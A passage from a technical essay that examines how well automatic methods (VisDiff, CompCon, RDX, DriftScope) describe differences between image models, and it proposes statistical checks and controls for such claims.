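| Artworks placed on stands or in frames | 0.64 | 0.66 | Long white lines |

No score changes by more than 0.02 between the collections, so the phrases are not specific to PartiPrompts. This is good evidence for the premise about prompts but not for the one about CLIP, because the same CLIP model produced both columns. If it scores version 2's images higher for "reflective surfaces" because they are sharper, it will do so on any prompts. Scoring a few dozen unrelated phrases would show how large this effect is. If those phrases averaged 0.60, a score of 0.64 would be only weak evidence that a phrase describes a real difference.

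The gaps in average saturation, 2.16 points on PartiPrompts and 4.47 on DiffusionDB (presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255), have the right sign, but they are much too small to explain the AUROC. If saturation follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation s in both sets, then

AUROC from saturation alone = Φ(gap / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reach 0.72 with a gap of 2.16, s would have to be about 2.6 points. Images range from nearly grey to vivid, so a value like 40 is more realistic, and it gives AUROCs of only about 0.52 and 0.53. With s = 40, and ignoring the pairing by prompt, the PartiPrompts gap is also just 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance. The DiffusionDB gap is nearly eight.

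Version 2's images are therefore slightly more saturated, at least on DiffusionDB, but CLIP must be responding mainly to something else when it scores "vibrant colors". The AUROC even fell a little from PartiPrompts to DiffusionDB while the saturation gap doubled. CLIP may be responding to the contrast between neighbouring colours, for example, or to the range of hues.

The phrase about frames has a similar problem. The gap between 13.6% and 5.4% of images with long white lines is far too large to be chance if each version generated 10,000 images. But a perfect yes-or-no detector of these lines would have an AUROC of only 0.54, so the lines alone can't account for the phrase's score of 0.66. The phrase also describes a framed artwork inside a scene, not a white margin around the whole image. Dunlap and colleagues connected the two by looking at the images, and their text changes the wording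 to "images with frames or borders". The edge detector counts white lines over 300 pixels long anywhere in the image, so it would also include a white door frame.

The borders are nevertheless the best-supported finding of the comparison. The evidence for higher saturation is also good, though the effect is tiny. The phrases about collages, contrast and reflective surfaces rest on CLIP's scores and an inspection of sample images. A short program could measure contrast, and people could count the reflective surfaces.

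None of this rules out the sampling settings, in particular the shared negative prompt. At each step, the sampler combines two of the model's noise estimates, one made with the prompt and one with the negative prompt, using a guidance scale of 7.5:

guided estimate = negative + 7.5 × (prompt − negative)

The image therefore moves towards the prompt and away from everything on the negative list, which includes "cropped" and "out of frame". A model that responds strongly to these terms might well leave a margin around its subject, which could account for some of the white borders. Regenerating the images with an empty negative prompt would test this. Image size is another possible cause, because version 2.1 works natively at 768 × 768 pixels and the images in the edge analysis were 512 × 512.

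VisDiff tells GPT-4 that the goal is to identify which model generated an image for an unseen prompt. Given the phrase "vibrant colors", CLIP can do this for about 70% of random pairs, but the published checks don't test whether a person given the same phrase could. If people managed only 52%, the phrase would not convey whatever CLIP is using.

### CLIP against ResNet

In the classifier comparison, one CLIP model is a classifier under study and a larger CLIP model ranks the phrases. The images that only the smaller model labelled correctly are ones it matches well to text. The larger model may also match them well to text in general, which would raise the score of almost any phrase. Unrelated phrases would again be a useful control.

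On ImageNet as a whole, ResNet-50 was right 75% of the time and CLIP 72%. Besides "people interacting with objects", the top phrases for the 100 classes where CLIP had its largest lead were "close-ups of everyday objects" and "brands and specific product labeling". The accuracies that Dunlap and colleagues give for the top five classes are all multiples of 0.02, which fits the 50 validation images that ImageNet has per class. The number of images that only CLIP got right then has to fall within a narrow range:

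| Class | CLIP | ResNet | Only CLIP right | Top phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco shop | 96% | 50% | 23 to 25 images | Sign hanging from the side of a building |
| Digital watch | 88% | 52% | 18 to 24 | Watches displayed in a group |
| Missile | 78% | 42% | 18 to 29 | People posing with large missiles |
| Pot pie | 98% | 66% | 16 or 17 | Comparison of food size to coins |
| Toyshop | 92% | 60% | 16 to 20 | People shopping in store |

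The phrase about coins describes 16 or 17 photographs of pies, so a few coins could have produced it. The classes are also the most extreme of 1,000, which is partly luck, so CLIP's lead would probably be smaller on new photographs of the same things.

ImageNetV2 provides new photographs, though Dunlap and colleagues also selected a new set of 100 classes for it. The top phrases there were "Interaction between humans and objects", "Daytime outdoor environments" and "Group gatherings or social interactions". People came up again, which gives the finding some support, at least as a description.

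Dunlap and colleagues draw conclusions that their phrases don't establish. They take "daytime outdoor environments" as a sign of CLIP's "temporal robustness", but a model robust to the time of day would also do well at night, which this phrase doesn't show. They also link the signs and brand names to earlier work in which CLIP responds to text in images. That is plausible for tobacco shops, and blurring the lettering in the tobacco shop photographs and running both classifiers again could settle it. If CLIP's accuracy dropped from 96% towards ResNet's 50% while ResNet's barely changed, the text would be the cause. If neither changed, the signs may appear just because the photographs were taken from the street, and CLIP may recognize the shop front in some other way.

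Such an experiment is easier with classifiers than with image generators, because the user can edit the input and keep everything else the same.

### ResNet's errors on images with people

The phrase "people interacting with objects" also came up when Dunlap and colleagues looked only at the mistakes of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. In this case they checked it with an object detector instead of CLIP, separating images that contain people from those that don't. To keep the mix of classes similar in the two groups, they used only classes with roughly equal numbers of images with and without people.

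| Model | With people | Without people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.24% | 69.96% | 2.72 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.75% | 72.30% | 3.55 |
| Both combined | 74.86% | 77.32% | 2.46 |

The paper describes the decline as 3% to 4%, but only ResNet-101's gap is in that range. The test is still good, because it turns the phrase into a yes-or-no attribute and uses a different model to count it. The attribute predicts errors in the expected direction for all three models, but these results aren't independent because the images are the same. For ResNet-50, the gap reaches two standard errors only if each group contains at least about 2,300 images.

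The effect is modest. If half the images contain people, ResNet-50's average error rate is 31.4%. If the model did as well on those images as on the others, the rate would fall to 30.0%, removing about 4% of the errors. For ResNet-101, the reduction would be about 6%. A developer who read that ResNet fails on "people interacting with objects" would probably expect a much larger effect.

The count also doesn't show that people cause the errors. In a photograph of someone holding a hammer, the hammer is smaller than in a photograph of a hammer alone, a hand may cover part of it, and the scene contains other objects that ResNet might label instead. Comparing images in which the object has the same size would remove the first difference. A better test would be to remove the person with an image editor and see whether the label becomes correct. This test would need a control in which the editor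 removes a patch of background of the same size instead, because the editing itself may affect ResNet's label.

### CompCon's reported social biases

The biases that CompCon reported are claims about people. For example, Dunlap and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generates "significantly more African American people" in media and communication jobs. The images that accompany CompCon's findings are random samples, but only from the search round with the highest share of diverging prompts, so they illustrate a difference without measuring how often it appears. CompCon calculates that share using CLIP, which introduces the errors described earlier.

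Anyone who wants to repeat such a claim should therefore check it with an independent count. The claim that SDXL-Lightning draws women in white-collar jobs with glasses involves comparisons between the two models, between women and men, and between kinds of job, so testing it takes eight rates, one for each combination. The prompts cover 84 jobs, with one prompt about a woman per job. If 40 of the jobs are white-collar and each model draws three images per prompt, there are 120 images of women in such jobs per model. A rate near 40% then has a standard error of about 4.5 points, or somewhat more because images for the same prompt resemble each other. This sample is large enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

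Race is much harder to count than glasses, which are easy, because raters can only judge how a generated person looks and may disagree. Several raters should judge each image without knowing the model or the job, and the result should include how often they agreed.

A difference between two models also doesn't show which is biased. If one model draws more African American journalists than another, the other may draw too few. Deciding which is biased requires either a standard from outside the comparison, such as employment statistics, or a judgement about what the images ought to show.

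Dunlap and colleagues also tried to explain why models differ by running CompCon on every pair of four models. PixArt and Playground 2.5 both generated flames for strong emotions, while SDXL-Lightning and Dreamlike Photoreal both generated women with glasses and short, straight hair for white-collar jobs. A shared base model doesn't explain these pairs, because Playground and SDXL-Lightning both build on SDXL but are in different pairs. Dunlap and colleagues suspect the training data, since the developers of PixArt and Playground both selected highly aesthetic images. That is a reasonable guess, but there are only three ways to divide four models into two pairs, so a theory that predicts one of them has a one in three chance of matching by coincidence.

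### Image grids instead of captions

Some methods start from the models' internals instead of captions. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, compare two models that turn images into embeddings. Their method, RDX, looks for images that one model places close together and the other does not:

1. Both models embed the same images. For each image, RDX ranks all the others by distance, separately for each model, so the nearest image has rank 1. Ranks are comparable even if the two models' distances have different scales.
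2. For each pair of images, it computes G = tanh(γ × (rank in A − rank in B) / the smaller rank). G is negative if A places the pair closer together, and γ controls how fast the value levels off.
3. It turns G into an affinity, exp(−βG), which is large when only A treats the two images as similar. A clustering algorithm then finds groups of images with high affinity.
4. It shows a grid of 9 to 25 images from each group. Swapping A and B gives the groups that only B has.

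The division in step 2 gives more weight to close neighbours. A pair ranked 1 in A and 101 in B gives (1 − 101)/1 = −100 before the tanh, while a pair ranked 500 in A and 600 in B gives only −0.2.

In the main result, RDX recovered differences that Kondapaneni and colleagues had created on purpose. In one test, they removed the score for spotted wings from a bird classifier that scores each image on 112 concepts. RDX's grids for the reduced version mixed birds with and without spots, and its grids for the full version showed mostly spotted wings. A standard method that analyses each model separately produced nearly identical grids for both versions, and those grids were unrelated to spots.

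RDX also had the best scores in every comparison with other methods, but this is less impressive because RDX selects for what the score measures, which is the share of image pairs in a grid that are closer together in A than in B. Kondapaneni and colleagues advise against optimizing this score, because two methods can score the same and still show quite different things.

A person using RDX still has to work out what the images in a grid share, even though the method avoids captions, which can lose detail, and a CLIP ranker, which can favour certain phrases. One test used pictures of four maple species to compare CLIP with a version trained further on nature photographs from iNaturalist. One grid shows leaves in autumn colours that only the retrained model groups together. All nine images are labelled as red maples, but a viewer might conclude that the model groups by season. Four of that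 model's five grids contain a single species each, which is hard to see for anyone who can't tell maples apart.

Kondapaneni and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe the maple, crow and raven grids, and they found the descriptions clear and helpful. But these descriptions share the problems of captions, because GPT-4o has to choose one of the many things that nine images have in common. They asked GPT-4o for consistent features of each grid, not for what distinguishes it from the other model's groups.

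A difference in grouping also may not affect what the models do. On the maples, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings was 79.6% accurate for the retrained model and 75.2% for the original. On one grid of nine images, mostly silver maples, the classifiers got 8 and 4 right. Even if every disagreement favoured the retrained model, four images are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125). Two other grids showed no such gap, and both classifiers did reasonably well on them. For crows and ravens, the accuracies were almost identical (79.0% and 78.7%), even though RDX found many differences in grouping, such as a group for footprints that only the original CLIP has.

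RDX ranks every pair of images, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of images. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested it on up to about 5,000 images. It also requires both models to process the same images, so it suits classifiers but not two text-to-image models, which generate different images.

### Searching for the prompts where two checkpoints diverge

In *DriftScope* (July 2026), Laria, Han and colleagues compare two checkpoints (saved versions) of a text-to-image model, one from before and one from after someone adapted it. The adaptation may teach the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, or remove an unwanted one, such as nudity. The question is which other words it affected. DriftScope searches for them as follows:

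1. It starts with a template such as "A photo of a [MASK]", and a language model fills the gap with a word.
2. Both checkpoints begin to draw the prompt from the same random noise. DriftScope compares their cross-attention maps, which link the words of the prompt to regions of the image, and adds up the absolute differences.
3. It adjusts the input to the language model so that the next word makes this total larger.
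4. After 500 such searches, 100 for each of five templates, it returns the five words that came up most often.

The same search in reverse finds words on which the checkpoints agree. To check the words, Laria and colleagues had both checkpoints draw 100 images for each one, with the same settings and random noise, and compared the images. If DriftScope works, the images for high-drift words should be less alike than those for low-drift words. ESD and SPM are methods for removing a subject, and DreamBooth is one for adding a subject. Each cell gives the value for high-drift words, followed by the one for low-drift words:

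| Adaptation | Base model | CLIP similarity of paired images | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.33 / 0.14 |
| ESD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.44 |
| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.50 |
| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.54 / 0.53 |

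DriftScope clearly found the right words for SPM. After SPM removed nudity, the high-drift words were "body", "woman", "baby", "goddess" and "sheet", and the low-drift words included "car" and "boat". The method hardly worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its scores for high-drift and low-drift words are almost equal there, and the two lists share at least two words for five of the six subjects tested. For a model that had learned a particular car, "girl", "woman", "man" and "boy" are on both lists.

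The cause of the difference is known in DriftScope, unlike in the comparisons of Stable Diffusion and of CompCon's four models. The checkpoints share their architecture and original weights, and the prompts, noise and settings are the same, so any difference in the images comes from the adaptation. Laria and colleagues also argue that the affected words depend on which subject the adaptation adds or removes. But each list of affected words comes from one adapted checkpoint, and a second training run on the same dog photographs might affect other words. Comparing two such runs would show how much of each list is due to the subject.

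DriftScope's output is also an incomplete explanation, because it identifies the prompt but not what changed in the image. Someone had to look at the images to find that, after ESD had removed nudity, prompts with "seal" produced a house instead of a marine animal and those with "boyfriend" produced a sketch instead of a portrait. VisDiff, by contrast, identifies an attribute but not the prompts. One could use DriftScope to select the prompts and then have people or a VLM describe the images.

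The search is slow and fails if the adaptation has damaged the model as a whole. It also needs access to both models' attention maps, so it can't be used on a commercial generator that only returns images.

The paper also includes a simple control, usable with any two generators, for checking how much of the measured drift is just noise. Before introducing DriftScope, Laria and colleagues measured how strongly thousands of images from each checkpoint activated a large number of automatically learned visual features. They then made the same comparison between two batches from a single model, with the same prompts but different random noise. The two batches barely differed, but most adapted models showed large differences on some features.

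### Checking one summary sentence

Suppose a summary of two generators contains the sentence "Model B's images look framed." The following check needs only the images. Its sample sizes are based on assumed true rates of 13.6% for B and 5.4% for A, which are the rates of white lines in the Stable Diffusion comparison.

1. **Turn the sentence into a yes-or-no question.** "Does a plain white band run along at least one whole edge of the image?" is a good one. "Does the image look framed?" is not, because it also covers paintings on walls. Two people answer it for 50 images. If they often disagree, they rewrite the question, for example to cover cream-coloured bands.

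2. **Choose new prompts.** These should come from the kind of requests the models will actually receive, and none should have played a part in writing the summary. With 100 prompts and one image per prompt from each model, the expected gap of 8.2 points is only two standard errors. With 400 prompts it is four.

3. **Draw several images per prompt.** Three from each model, with different random seeds, make 2,400 images for 400 prompts. Images for the same prompt are not independent, so the rate for each prompt should be averaged first, and the standard error should come from the 400 differences between the models.

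4. **Count blind.** A program shuffles the images and hides the model's name and the prompt. At three seconds per image, one person needs two hours. A second person repeats a few hundred of them to measure agreement.

5. **Compare each model with itself.** The rate for A's first seed minus the rate for A's second seed should be close to zero, and the same goes for B. The gap between A and B should also have the same sign for all three seeds.

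6. **Change the settings.** The user generates the images again without a negative prompt, then with a different guidance scale, and then at each model's native size. If the gap disappears without the negative prompt, the sentence needs a condition, such as "when the negative prompt includes 'cropped'".

7. **Look for a narrower explanation.** If all the borders are on images of posters, B may simply draw posters more often. In that case, the borders should be counted separately for posters and for everything else.

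8. **Let people use the sentence.** One group reads it and then decides which of two images for the same prompt is B's. A second group does the same with a sentence from an unrelated comparison.

The result of the last step depends heavily on how many images people see at once. Someone who sees one image from each model and picks the one with the border, guessing if both or neither have one, will be right about 54% of the time (½ + 0.082/2). It takes around 600 answers to distinguish that from guessing. With 20 images from each model side by side, picking the set with more borders is right about 81% of the time, and a few dozen answers are enough.

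It also helps to give a third group the question from step 1 instead of the original sentence. If people who read "white band along one edge" can pick out B's images and people who read "look framed" can't, the difference is real and the summary only needs better wording.
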